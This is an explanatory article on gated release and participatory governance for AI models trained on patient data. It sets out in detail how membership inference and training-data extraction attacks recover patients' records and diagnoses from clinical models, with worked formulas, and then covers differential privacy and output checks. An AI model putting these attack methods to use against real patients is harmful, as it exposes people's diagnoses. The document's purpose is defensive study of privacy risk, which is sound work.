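# Gated release and participatory governance for AI models trained on sensitive human data

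## Sensitive data, trained models and the two safeguards

Gated release and participatory governance are two ways to protect people whose personal information was used to train an AI model. Under gated release, the model's holder gives it only to people who meet set conditions. Under participatory governance, the people described by the data take part in decisions about the model, in roles ranging from advising to full control. The choice between the two, or a mix of them, comes up whenever a hospital, research funder or health service lets developers train a model on its records.

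Human data are sensitive if their exposure or misuse can hurt the people they describe or those people's group. Examples include health records, genomes, brain recordings, conversations with crisis lines, and data that a culture protects, such as recordings of a minority's speech. Official lists differ in what they include. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds a large share of medical research, and its draft policy for that research listed genomic data, personal health data, precise location and images of the face or head, among others (NIH, 2025). For data not on the list, institutions would have to consider whether the information relates to stigmatising traits or illegal behaviour, whether people might see it as harming a group, and whether someone with unusual attributes would be easy to identify.

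Most medical models learn from de-identified data, meaning records stripped of names and other direct identifiers. Under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, a hospital can de-identify records either by removing 18 categories of identifier, provided it has no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify anyone, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. The GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, is harder to satisfy. *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, 2026) explains that the GDPR covers records for as long as somebody can reasonably link them to an individual. De-identified text can often still be linked in this way, because a detail such as "the village's only pharmacist, whose twin died last spring" can identify a person without naming them.

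A hypothetical hospital has trained a language model, a program that learns to predict the next words in a text, on the de-identified notes of 100,000 patients. It wants to release the model. Other hospitals would use it to draft discharge summaries, university researchers would like to study it, and a company hopes to build a product on it. The patients include people with HIV, people who arrived after a suicide attempt, and most members of a small ethnic community nearby. If the de-identification software missed an identifier for only one patient in a thousand, the training text would still contain identifiers for 100 people.

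### What training leaves in the weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and a language model typically has billions of them. At each step of training, the software compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, then adjusts the weights to make the right word a little more likely. A passage that recurs many times in training, or is very unusual, can shape the weights so strongly that the model will reproduce it when given a suitable opening. This is called memorisation, and it can happen even though the finished model doesn't store patient notes as separate files. Hospital notes are prone to it because clinicians copy text from one visit's note into the next.

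In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) measured how much of patients' records a language model reproduces after training on them. They further trained an existing model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients of small American family practices. Then they had it write notes about particular patients, varying what the person asking already knew. When that person knew only a patient's age, gender, marital status, occupation and number of children, on average 4.8% of the generated note matched the patient's real notes. When the prompt contained roughly what an appointment reminder does (the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the provider's name and the practice's location), 95.9% of the generated notes included a passage copied word for word from that patient's record.

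The hospital with de-identified notes should expect lower figures, because Ronaghi and colleagues left the names in and chose only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, to study the people a leak would hurt most. Also, 36% of the text copied under the appointment-reminder prompt was template wording such as "negative for chest pain". Even so, the experiment is good evidence that weights can hold long stretches of a medical record.

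A hospital can't recall either a paper or a model's weights after release, but its researchers can read every sentence and table of a paper before it goes out. Nobody can read weights that way, so the hospital can only probe the model with the tests it has. Anyone who downloads the weights can keep probing for years with better tests, train the model further and pass it on. Tonekaboni and colleagues count downloadable weights among the riskier forms of release for these reasons.

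Suppose somebody finds a prompt, a year after release, that makes the model print a patient's psychiatric history. The hospital can switch off or retrain the model if it runs only on the hospital's computers, but if other people hold copies, the hospital has no technical means of fixing any copy except its own. The same problem arises when a patient withdraws consent, and removing one person's influence from a model's weights is difficult even if the hospital has the only copy.

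### Four kinds of downstream harm

Downstream harm is harm that occurs after release, to people in the data or to others like them. The most familiar kind is exposure of a person in the data. In the experiment by Ronaghi and colleagues, the appointment details were enough to extract diagnoses as well as text. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 perfectly separates patients who have a diagnosis from those who do not, the model scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. A billing clerk or a member of the household could easily have those appointment details, and the consequences of disclosure range from discrimination at work to violence at home. Exposure can also happen without any copied text. Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given person's record was in its training data. If every record came from a cancer clinic, learning that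 a person's record was included is enough to reveal a diagnosis.

A model can also harm a group without identifying any of its members. If the hospital's notes about the small community nearby mention heavy drinking more often than other notes do, the model may start to suggest alcohol problems in the draft summary of any patient from that community. The stigma would then fall even on members who do not drink and those who have never been to the hospital. NIH's *Responsible Use of Human Genomic Data Informational Resource* already treats the potential for group harm as a reason to keep even genomic summary statistics under controlled access.

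Someone could also misuse a model to infer the traits of people whose data it was not trained on. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe models that infer other illnesses, past hospital stays or a rare diagnosis from limited information, such as a scan or part of a medication list. An insurer could enter what it knows about an applicant who was never a patient at the hospital. Removing any one patient's record from the training data would not protect the applicant, because the inference relies on patterns across many patients.

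It is less clear how well such inference works. Ronaghi and colleagues also tested matched patients whose notes were not in the model's training data. Their averages give a rough score for these patients of about 0.52 when the prompt held the appointment details, and about 0.57 when it held demographic facts, a name and a partial medication list from which the researchers had removed drugs that would reveal the diagnosis. That model was therefore almost useless for inferring the diagnoses of people outside its training data. A model built for prediction, or one that reads scans, might do much better.

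The remaining kind of harm is use beyond what people agreed to, which can occur even when no data leaks. Researchers at two London universities trained Foresight, a model that predicts health outcomes, on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England. According to NIHR UCLH BRC's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, the pilot ran entirely inside the secure data environment of NHS England, the body that runs the health service there, but family doctors still objected. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* reported that the doctors' joint IT committee said it had not known the model was trained on patient data collected for Covid-19 research. The Royal College of General Practitioners took up the complaint, describing it as a worry about data "being used beyond its scope" (RCGP, 2025).

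NHS England paused the project, and its *Foresight AI case study* still listed it as paused in July 2026. Whether the training exceeded the agreed purpose is debatable, because NHS England presents Foresight as a way to predict health outcomes following the pandemic. The doctors were concerned that patients who lose trust in how the health service handles their records have lost something, even if no stranger ever reads those records. This concern is also a possible reply to the argument that patients here were wronged but not harmed.

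### How the safeguards divide the work

With gated release, people would have to apply for the hospital's model, and an access committee would approve or refuse each request. Successful applicants would sign a data use agreement, a contract that might forbid them to pass the model on or to try to identify patients. Giving the model to anyone who registers hardly counts as gated release, and under its 2025 draft NIH would not count a repository that requires only registration as controlled access. The hospital could also offer hosted access, keeping the weights and letting users send queries to a model on its own computers.

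Staged release means widening access in steps, with a decision before each step. The hospital might begin with its own clinicians, then add three partner hospitals and later any approved researcher. OpenAI's staged release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 is a well-known precedent, though it did not involve patient data. The steps are worth the delay only if the hospital learns something at each one and is prepared to stop, because it cannot recall the weights once they are public.

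Participatory governance concerns who makes these decisions. Patients might advise the hospital through a panel or sit on the access committee. If the nearby community held a binding vote on any release, that would be co-governance, in which a community shares decision-making power. Neither safeguard replaces the other. Foresight stayed inside a secure environment, but that did not help doctors who had not heard what the data were for. A patient panel cannot detect a phone number memorised in a model's nine billion weights.

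Many organisations structure decisions about access with the Five Safes, a framework that began in official statistics. The framework's website, Five Safes, lists five questions. Is the project appropriate, lawful and ethical? Can the people be trusted? Is there a disclosure risk in the data? Does the setting limit unauthorised use and mistakes? Are the outputs non-disclosive? HDR UK's *Five Safe Framework* treats the answers as adjustable controls, so a weakness on one can call for more strictness on another. A range of British trusted research environments, secure computing platforms where approved researchers analyse data that should not leave, adopted the scheme in 2020, according to UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework*. A trained model fits the framework awkwardly because it is an output of the research, yet its recipient can query it much like a dataset. Once the weights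 leave, the hospital also no longer controls the setting, so the other four controls have to provide more of the protection.

### Where the controls came from

Controlled access to data developed in genomics, a field that began with a commitment to openness. In 1991 the funders of the Human Genome Project called for rapid public release of its data. Researchers at first relied on de-identification to protect donors, according to *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research*. In 2004 Lin and colleagues showed that 30 to 80 single-letter variations in DNA (SNPs) can be enough to single out a person. Two years later NIH set up dbGaP, a controlled-access database. Under its policy for studies that search whole genomes for links to disease, anyone could download summary statistics, but investigators had to apply to a data access committee for individual records.

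The open tier rested on an assumption that nobody could find one person in the pooled figures of hundreds or thousands. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that this was wrong, detecting people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA in a mixture. For each SNP *j* their method compares three numbers: the person's own value *Y* (0, 0.5 or 1), the frequency *M* in the mixture and the frequency *P* in a reference population. The quantity of interest is

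*D*ⱼ = |*Y*ⱼ − *P*ⱼ| − |*Y*ⱼ − *M*ⱼ|

which is positive when the person lies closer to the mixture than to the reference population. The effect at a single SNP is tiny. If 999 people have an average frequency of 0.3 and somebody with the value 1 joins them, the pooled frequency moves to 0.3007. But these small shifts all lean the same way for a person who is in the pool, and over many thousands of SNPs they add up to a clear signal.

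On 25 August 2008, before the paper appeared, NIH took the pooled files off its public sites and moved them behind the application process. The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium and the Broad Institute removed similar data. NIH (2008) knew of no one who had used the technique to compromise its datasets, and pointed out that an attacker would first need a profile of at least 10,000 SNPs from the person in question. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DNA profiles blocked from public access*, the files covered more than 60,000 patients and had begun to go online eight months before the withdrawal. Anyone who had already downloaded them presumably still had them. NIH also acknowledged in *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008) that the same kind of figures had appeared in journal articles, talks and other databases.

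Ten years later NIH partly reversed itself, having concluded that open summary results posed a low risk to participants' privacy and had great potential benefits. It reopened the results of most studies but kept extra protection available for some. *Access to Genomic Summary Results*, a statement from NIH's genome institute, NHGRI, gives studies of isolated populations and of rare or stigmatising traits as examples. For most studies, the 2008 closure therefore looks more cautious than necessary, although NIH could hardly have known that at the time.

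Clinical data moved in the same direction more gradually. *From PhysioNet to Foundation Models* (Clifford, 2026) traces open health data back to a 1980 collection of 48 half-hour heart recordings, which its makers mailed to laboratories on magnetic tape. By June 2025 PhysioNet, the archive that grew out of that work, hosted 215 databases, plus over 150 others that require credentialed access and hold much more data.

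NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) extended the access controls on genomic data to generative models trained on it, classing the models and their weights as derivatives of the controlled data. Researchers with NIH's approval may train such models. Pending further guidance, they may share them only with collaborators who also have approval, and they must give them up when the project closes.

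Community claims over data have a different origin from the genomic controls, which arose from a fear of identification and rely on a funder or agency to protect individuals. Indigenous data sovereignty, the claim of Indigenous peoples to govern data about themselves, is based on the group's own authority. Clifford, a long-standing advocate of open data, makes a related argument about the Global South, which medical datasets barely cover. Clifford wants far more data from Africa, Asia and Latin America, but also wants governments to ensure that those regions control its commercial use and that their populations share in the profits. Confidentiality alone would not meet that demand, because a committee in Boston could protect a Kenyan hospital's records without giving Kenyans control over their commercial use or a share of the profits.

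## How a model can expose or harm the people it was trained on

How strictly a hospital should control its model depends on what information others can extract from it. Most of the evidence comes from researchers' own attacks on models. Researchers have studied membership inference more closely than most other attacks and often judge defences by how well they resist it.

### Telling members from non-members

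Membership inference attacks try to determine whether a record was in a model's training data. They work because a model usually gives the right answer a slightly higher probability on records it was trained on than on similar records outside that data. A high probability is weak evidence by itself, because some records are easy for any model. The strongest attacks therefore use a likelihood ratio, which compares the model's score for a record with scores from other models trained with and without that record.

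Suppose an attacker has a patient's chest X-ray, and a hospital's diagnostic model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 97%. The attacker trains reference models on similar data, including the X-ray in half of the training sets, and records the probability *p* that each model gives to the same diagnosis. Converting each *p* to ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) spreads out the values near 100%, so that the scores in each half form a roughly bell-shaped curve. If the scores average 3.5 for models trained with the X-ray and 2.0 for those trained without it, both with a standard deviation of 0.5, then the hospital's model, which scores 3.48, falls where the "with" curve is about 80 times as high as the "without" curve. This is strong evidence that the X-ray was in the training data. The attacker concludes that it was if the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

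Two rates describe how well such an attack works. The true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. Raising the threshold for flagging someone lowers both rates.

The false-positive rate matters a great deal when members are rare. For example, the hospital might train a model on the 1,000 patients of its HIV clinic, and someone with stolen records of 100,000 local people, including those patients, might want to know who attends. An attack with a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 500 of the clinic's patients and 99 of the other 99,000 people. A flagged person would then have a 500/599, or about 83%, chance of being a patient. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack would flag 990 people who aren't patients, and the chance would drop to 34%.

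### What the average hides

Until recently, medical models looked fairly safe from this attack. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested Llemr, a language model that answers questions about health records, on 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 from outside it. The attack scored 0.54 on the AUC, the 0.5-to-1 scale already used for diagnoses, which is barely better than chance. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it identified 1.46% of members. Rewording the questions, as an attacker without the exact text would have to, made almost no difference. In the HIV clinic example, an attack this weak would raise the probability that a flagged person is a member from 1% to about 1.5%.

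Those figures are averages over all records, and an average can look harmless even if a few patients are badly exposed. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured the risk patient by patient. They used seven clinical datasets: two of chest X-rays, and one each of mammograms, skin photographs, eye images, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, every one on a random half of the patients. Any given record was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 100, which allowed the researchers to calculate an AUC for that record alone:

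AUC = Φ( (μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ²_in + σ²_out) )

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the converted scores from models with the record ("in") and without it ("out"), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the chest X-ray in the example above, the formula gives Φ(1.5/0.71), or 0.98. Each patient's score was the highest among their records, because recognising one record is enough to recognise the patient.

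Across the datasets, the attack did little better than guessing on average, but a small group of patients had scores close to 1. Poor training does not explain these high scores, because Knolle and colleagues took explicit steps against overfitting (fitting the training records so closely that performance on new ones suffers), and their models came within a few percentage points of published diagnostic results. Having several hospitals train a model jointly while each keeps its own data would not help, since the attack needs only the finished model.

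The number of exposed patients rose steeply with model size. On the skin photographs, no patient reached an AUC of 0.95 with the smallest model, but 1 in 10,000 did with the next largest, then 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 10. The larger models also diagnosed skin disease much better, which would give a developer reason to choose them. But on one of the chest X-ray datasets, the largest models exposed more patients and were worse at diagnosis than the smaller ones.

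Patients from small groups were often more exposed. In the emergency-department data, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, appeared among the most vulnerable 1% of records more than twice as often as expected from their share of the whole dataset. Black patients appeared 31% more often than expected and cancer patients 18% more often. In the mammography data, images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common in the most vulnerable 1% as expected, although the models had learned only to predict breast density and had never received the tumour findings. Most of the heavily overrepresented groups supplied less than a fifth of their dataset's records. However, overrepresentation correlated only weakly to moderately with group size, so rarity is at best part of the explanation.

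If the two curves have equal spread, an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% will detect a patient whose record has an AUC of 0.95 only about 22% of the time. Reaching the 50% in the HIV clinic example requires an AUC of almost 0.99. However, an attacker who trains enough reference models can work out which records are easy to recognise and attack only those.

Training hundreds of models takes a lot of computing power, but newer attacks need only one or two. Knolle and colleagues attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models using a single ready-made model as the reference, which an ordinary computer can handle. The attacks reached AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The members and non-members in this test came from different hospitals, so some of the separation may reflect differences between the hospitals' images. The researchers acknowledge this mismatch and point out that a real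 attacker would face it too.

They also state several limits. They audited models that classify, not ones that generate text or images, and it remains an open question whether other attacks affect patients as unevenly. Because computing power was limited, they shrank most images to 64 by 64 pixels. The skin dataset has no patient identifiers, so they had to treat every photograph as if it showed a different person. They also assumed an attacker who can only send queries to the model. They consider an attacker with access to the weights unrealistic in a careful deployment, but a hospital that publishes its weights gives attackers that access, and its patients could face more risk than the audit found.

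Later work with the same method shows that leakage depends heavily on the model's design. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) took existing models that turn a chest X-ray into a list of numbers and trained small classifiers on those numbers. With one such model and a classifier with a hidden layer, the attack reached an average AUC of 0.91, far above the 0.5 expected by chance, and caught 12.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. In the clinic example, a person flagged at those rates would have about a 56% chance of being a member. A simpler, linear classifier on the same numbers cut the attack's AUC to 0.69 and the share of members caught to 2.9%, and was no worse at diagnosis.

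De-identification doesn't prevent membership inference either, because the attack doesn't need names. *De-identification is not enough*, a comparison of de-identified and synthetic clinical notes, reports that an attack achieved an AUC of 0.79 against a classifier trained on 8,066 de-identified notes to assign diagnosis codes.

### Getting text and diagnoses out

Extraction goes further than membership inference because the attacker recovers training content from the model. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* describes one method, in which the attacker has the model generate a lot of text and scores each passage with both that model and a second one. If the first model gives a passage a far higher probability than the second does, the passage probably comes from the first model's training data. Rare and unique sequences leak at much higher rates than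 common text, according to the same review. Hospital notes contain many such sequences, and copying between visits repeats them. Of the revealing, patient-specific passages that Ronaghi and colleagues extracted, 37.5% occurred in more than one of that patient's notes.

Early attempts to extract health information from clinical models failed. Ronaghi and colleagues recount that in 2021, Lehman and colleagues trained BERT, an older language model, on hospital notes and could not get meaningful health information out of it. Newer models write long passages and leak more.

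For *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), Li, Qian and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to diagnose disease from 10,000 inpatient records of the Yale New Haven Health System. Training raised the accuracy of its first diagnosis from 48.6% to 54.8%. When the researchers prompted the model with text from the training records, it reproduced 3,192 items of legally protected health information in 10,000 outputs: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of these items, such as the name of a doctor who signed a report, would harm nobody.

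The team also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the source records. They found 30 protected items that the detection software had missed and 98 sensitive details outside the standard definition, such as alcohol problems or a death in the family. The records were not de-identified, so a hospital that removes identifiers before training would leak less. But it would probably use similar software, which would not remove details such as alcohol problems.

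Leakage depended heavily on the length of the prompt. With an opening of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), 2.3% of outputs contained a copied run of 30 tokens; with 500 tokens, 28.2% did. Even before training on the records, the model produced such runs in 7.2% of outputs, presumably because medical records share so much standard wording. The difference between the rates before and after training is therefore a better measure of memorisation than the raw figure.

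Stopping training early was only a partial remedy. In a related model, copying had already risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnosis kept improving until the seventh. Further training for a new purpose did not erase the memorised passages either. When Li and colleagues tested a medical model before and after such training, as much as 87% of the memorised passages were common to both versions. A company that adapts the hospital's model could therefore pass many of these passages on to its customers.

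Training data can also be extracted from DNA models. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) describes an attack that uses only a model's outputs to recover long training sequences from the released version of Evo 2 7B, which predicts DNA as other models predict text. Such an attack would be particularly serious for a model trained on patients' genomes, because the DNA itself can identify a patient.

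Models trained on coded records (diagnoses, drugs and test results without free text) seem to leak less. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) reports six tests of EHRMamba2, which predicts the next codes in a patient's history. A sensitive diagnosis counted as disclosed if it appeared in more than 30% of the histories generated for a patient. Prompts with only the patient's age never led to a disclosure. When prompts contained the patient's first 50 codes, leaving out any that revealed the diagnosis, the model disclosed a mental-health condition for 202 prompts and was right for 72% of them, but it found only 11% of the patients who had one. It disclosed an infectious disease for 23 prompts, was right for 41% of them, and found 2% of the patients who had one. Membership inference showed no statistically significant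 difference between patients who were in the training data and those who were not.

Such a model is designed to predict diagnoses, so a correct diagnosis is not necessarily a leak. In one case the model generated a diagnosis of HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, which might have led a doctor to suspect the same. In another it generated a diagnosis of alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old from a prompt that contained little more than a history of falls. To tell memorisation from medical inference, Tonekaboni and colleagues changed only the patient's age. They took a sharp shift in the prediction as a sign that the model had memorised an individual.

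That test is suggestive at best, because alcohol abuse does vary with age, so a model could shift its prediction without having memorised anyone. The comparison by Ronaghi and colleagues with matched patients outside the training data is stronger evidence. The average AUC for sensitive diagnoses was 0.22 higher for patients in the training data than for the matched patients when the prompt included appointment details, but there was no difference when it included only demographic facts.

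### What the attacker already has

Most of these attacks require the attacker to already know something about the target. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who worked on the EHRMamba2 tests, argues in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI* that an attack poses very little risk of harm if the attacker must know the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests. Somebody with that much of a record, she says, has little reason to attack a model for more. Membership inference looks especially open to this objection. In the Technical University of Munich press release *Study reveals privacy risks in medical AI* (2026), Georg Kaissis, one of the researchers behind the seven-dataset audit, says an attacker needs access to the model, the target's record, and models of their own trained on similar data.

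In an Imperial College London article by Ruth Ntumba, Ben Glocker gives the example of a model that predicts from a routine blood test whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's cancer. The blood test alone does not show that someone has cancer, but everyone in the training data had it. An attacker who has only a person's blood test can therefore learn that the person had cancer by establishing that the test was in the training data. Such records are not hard to obtain. According to MIT News, the US health department logged 747 breaches of health information in 24 months, each affecting more than 500 people.

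The attacker may not need the complete record either. Knolle and colleagues repeated their attack on the emergency-department data with only 20 of the 64 items in each record, including age, sex, main complaint and vital signs. The attack's success generally fell, but some patients still had high scores. The same was true of electrocardiograms when the attacker had only one of the twelve signals.

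I think both sides are right about different models.

Learning that someone's notes were among the 100,000 patients' used to train the hospital's model reveals only that the person was once a patient there, so Ghassemi's objection largely holds. For the HIV clinic's model, the same knowledge reveals the person's diagnosis. Extraction is the greater worry with the hospital's model, because the details in an appointment reminder can be enough to draw out sensitive information. When Ronaghi and colleagues' model disclosed abortion, bipolar disorder or HIV in response to such details, it was right at least 98% of the time. About half of the test patients had the condition in question, so the figure would be lower in a population where few do.

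### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any attack of this kind can achieve, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. During training, the software caps the influence of each record on every update of the weights and then adds random noise to the update. Training thereby becomes a random procedure *M* that turns a dataset into a model. Let *D* be a dataset and *D*′ the same dataset with one record added or removed. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

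Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

A small ε means that one record can hardly change the probability of any outcome. The term δ is a small extra allowance, which Knolle and colleagues set to one divided by the number of records.

The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Whatever method an attacker uses, some possible models lead to the verdict "member" and the rest do not. Let *S* be the set of models that lead to "member", let *D* contain the target's record and let *D*′ lack it. Then Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] is the true-positive rate and Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] is the false-positive rate, so

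true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

Applying the definition to the verdict "not a member" also limits the true-positive rate to at most 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − false-positive rate − δ). The table shows the tighter of the two limits at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ignoring δ, and what it would mean in the HIV clinic example, where 1% of candidates are members.

| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate | Highest probability that a flagged person is a member |
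|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.74% | 7% |
| 4 | 5.5% | 36% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 91% |

With ε = 1, the attack that identified clinic patients with 83% probability becomes nearly useless. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981 and the first formula gives 298%, which sets no limit because it exceeds 100%. So ε = 8 alone guarantees practically nothing against this attack.

Differential privacy can protect people better than a single (ε, δ) pair suggests. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) examines the 2020 US census, for which the Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61. The Bureau had converted a more detailed guarantee into one (ε, δ) pair, which lost much of the information. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the original guarantee is as strong as ε = 4.25 and caps an attacker's true-positive rate at about 70%, whereas the published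 pair allows almost 100%.

The same thing can happen at ε = 8. If the protection is a single addition of normally distributed noise, with δ at one in 100,000, Terada and colleagues' formulas give a cap of about 8% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That is a real limit, but a flagged person in the clinic example could still have a 44% probability of being a member. These caps describe the worst case, and known attacks often achieve less. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) suggests narrowing the gap with audits, which measure how well actual attacks perform and so give a lower bound on ε.

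The protection also depends on what counts as one record. When Knolle and colleagues trained models with differential privacy, the risk to patients fell as ε fell, but at ε = 1 some patients' scores exceeded the theoretical limit because the guarantee covered single records and many patients had several. Removing a patient's *k* records one at a time multiplies the permitted change by e^ε each time, so the guarantee for the patient is only *k*ε. The mammography dataset has between 18 and 19 images per woman on average, so an ε of 1 per image becomes an average of more than 18 per woman. Defining *D*′ as the dataset without any of the patient's records fixes this, but it requires more noise for the same ε.

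The mathematics of these privacy guarantees is better settled than their effect on accuracy. Knolle and colleagues cite four studies, one on medical imaging, two on image classification and one on language models, as evidence that a model can have strong guarantees while losing very little predictive performance. They also write that a trade-off between privacy and performance is probably unavoidable, particularly for rare diseases, because a model has to fit unusual records closely to do well on unusual patients.

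These statements are compatible if the loss of accuracy is small on average but falls mostly on patients with rare conditions. An average accuracy figure could then hide that loss, just as an average AUC hid the risk. Before choosing ε, a hospital would want to check accuracy separately for its smaller patient groups. In Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*, Knolle says that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy.

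### Harms that no privacy test detects

Membership tests and differential privacy both compare a model with one that lacks a particular person's data, so neither accounts for harm that would occur either way. Suppose the model that suggests alcohol problems for anyone from the small community near the hospital was trained on notes from 3,000 community members. Leaving out one member's notes would change almost nothing, so the model could satisfy a very strict guarantee and still stigmatise all of them. Extending the guarantee to the whole community would multiply ε by 3,000 and leave no protection. Adding enough noise to make up for that would stop the model from learning anything useful about the community's health.

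Askari and Golnari review studies that found models can predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray, which clinicians cannot do by looking at it. Other studies in their review found that X-ray classifiers more often mislabel sick patients as healthy if the patients are female, young, Black or on low incomes. Both problems can affect people who were not in the training data. Anyone with a stranger's X-ray and a suitable model can try to infer the stranger's race, and the missed diagnoses affect patients who come to the hospital after the model is finished.

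Askari and Golnari tested whether these problems share a cause with privacy leakage. In the larger part of their study, they measured 72 associations between how strongly a model encoded patients' sex, race or age and how easily those patients could be recognised as members of the training set. All 72 were statistically equivalent to zero. Askari and Golnari then erased most of the demographic information that a simple classifier could read from the models' output. Membership leakage stayed the same, while the gaps between age groups in missed diagnoses shrank. A hospital could therefore train with a small ε, pass every membership test and still release a model that misses disease more often in Black patients than in white ones.

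## Testing a model before it leaves a secure environment

Before a model is released, staff can use the attacks that researchers use to study leakage as safety tests. Suppose the hospital keeps its records in a trusted research environment (TRE), where a university team trains a model to predict which patients will be readmitted within 30 days. The team wants to take the model out and try it on patients elsewhere. Before any file leaves a TRE, staff inspect it for anything that could reveal information about a person. This inspection is called an output check, and many TREs call the checkpoint an airlock.

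### Why checks for tables fail on models

Output checkers have long experience with tables and graphs, and they use simple rules for them. One rule sets a minimum count for every cell of a table, such as ten people. If a table shows three patients with HIV in one village, the checker can have the researchers merge the village with its neighbours. The rule works because each cell describes a definite set of people that someone can count.

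A neural network has no such cells. Nearly every weight depends a little on every patient, so each weight would pass a minimum-count rule with thousands of people behind it, even if the weights together can reproduce one patient's record. GRAIMATTER, a DARE UK-funded project on releasing models from TREs, found that people can't tell by looking at a model whether it reveals confidential information. According to the project's report, DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), even models that specialists consider simple are usually too big to view easily. The GRAIMATTER team also warned that a model may itself count as personal data, because attackers can sometimes use it to work out information about the people in the training records.

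Some models contain patients' records outright. A nearest-neighbour model classifies a new patient by looking up the most similar patients in its training data, so its file has to include that data. A support vector machine often keeps some training records for use in its calculations. Anyone who opens such a file can read those records without attacking the model.

### What GRAIMATTER recommended

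The GRAIMATTER team recommended that researchers and TRE staff discuss these risks at the application stage. Later, staff with machine-learning expertise would run simulated attacks on the finished model. The TRE would withhold some patients' data from the researchers for these attacks, because a membership test needs people who resemble the training patients but were not among them. Using patients from the same hospital avoids the mismatch between hospitals that affected Knolle and colleagues' test of public chest X-ray models, but it leaves the researchers with fewer patients to train on.

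Models that store records would need extra protection, as would deep neural networks, which have so many weights that they may memorise training data. Researchers could train these models on aggregated data or use differential privacy. The team also advised TREs to keep treating synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) as personal data, so that researchers could not use it to avoid the checks.

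A TRE could also limit the queries that users send to a model after release, because an attacker who can ask only a few questions learns less. The team wanted an outside party to test any such limits, and wanted contracts to specify who is responsible for them. It also recommended licence terms for end users. Many TREs keep a public register of the projects that use their data, and the team wanted these registers to list trained models too, with details of their release and controls.

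### One model's path to the airlock

Four years later, several members of the GRAIMATTER team published *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its framework, RELEASE-AI, divides the whole life of a project into six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. The framework assigns each of its 28 practical statements to a role, such as researcher or TRE operator, and grades it as something that person must, should or could do, so a TRE with little money can see where to start.

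Two British TREs have published similar procedures: the Health Informatics Centre (HIC) at the University of Dundee and the Eastern England Secure Data Environment, hosted by Cambridge University Hospitals. These procedures give a fair idea of what would happen to the readmission model in each phase.

During design, the university team would tell the TRE that it plans to train a model and take it out. HIC may then ask for a triage form, which staff review again when the model is ready, according to HIC's *Disclosure control of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning models*. HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* says researchers should keep a description of their training data, including how they transformed it and what they assumed. Declaring plans early can save a lot of work. For example, if the researchers planned to use a nearest-neighbour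 model, staff could steer them towards a type that doesn't store records.

In a July self-assessment, Eastern England SDE (2026) reports that its data access committee sees the expected outputs when it decides on a project. HIC checks contracts and ethics approvals, particularly if a company is involved. HIC also warns researchers that it can't guarantee release, so a team might spend a year on a model that never leaves the secure environment.

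By default, Eastern England supplies data in which every patient shares identifying characteristics with some minimum number of others, so a model can memorise less about any one of them. Under the procedure it published in March (Eastern England SDE, 2026), researchers use software to look for risky settings while they are building the model.

In the evaluation phase, the team measures how well the model predicts. HIC asks for these results and the size of the model files. If the model is much more accurate on the patients it was trained on than on other patients, it has probably overfitted, and membership inference will be easier.

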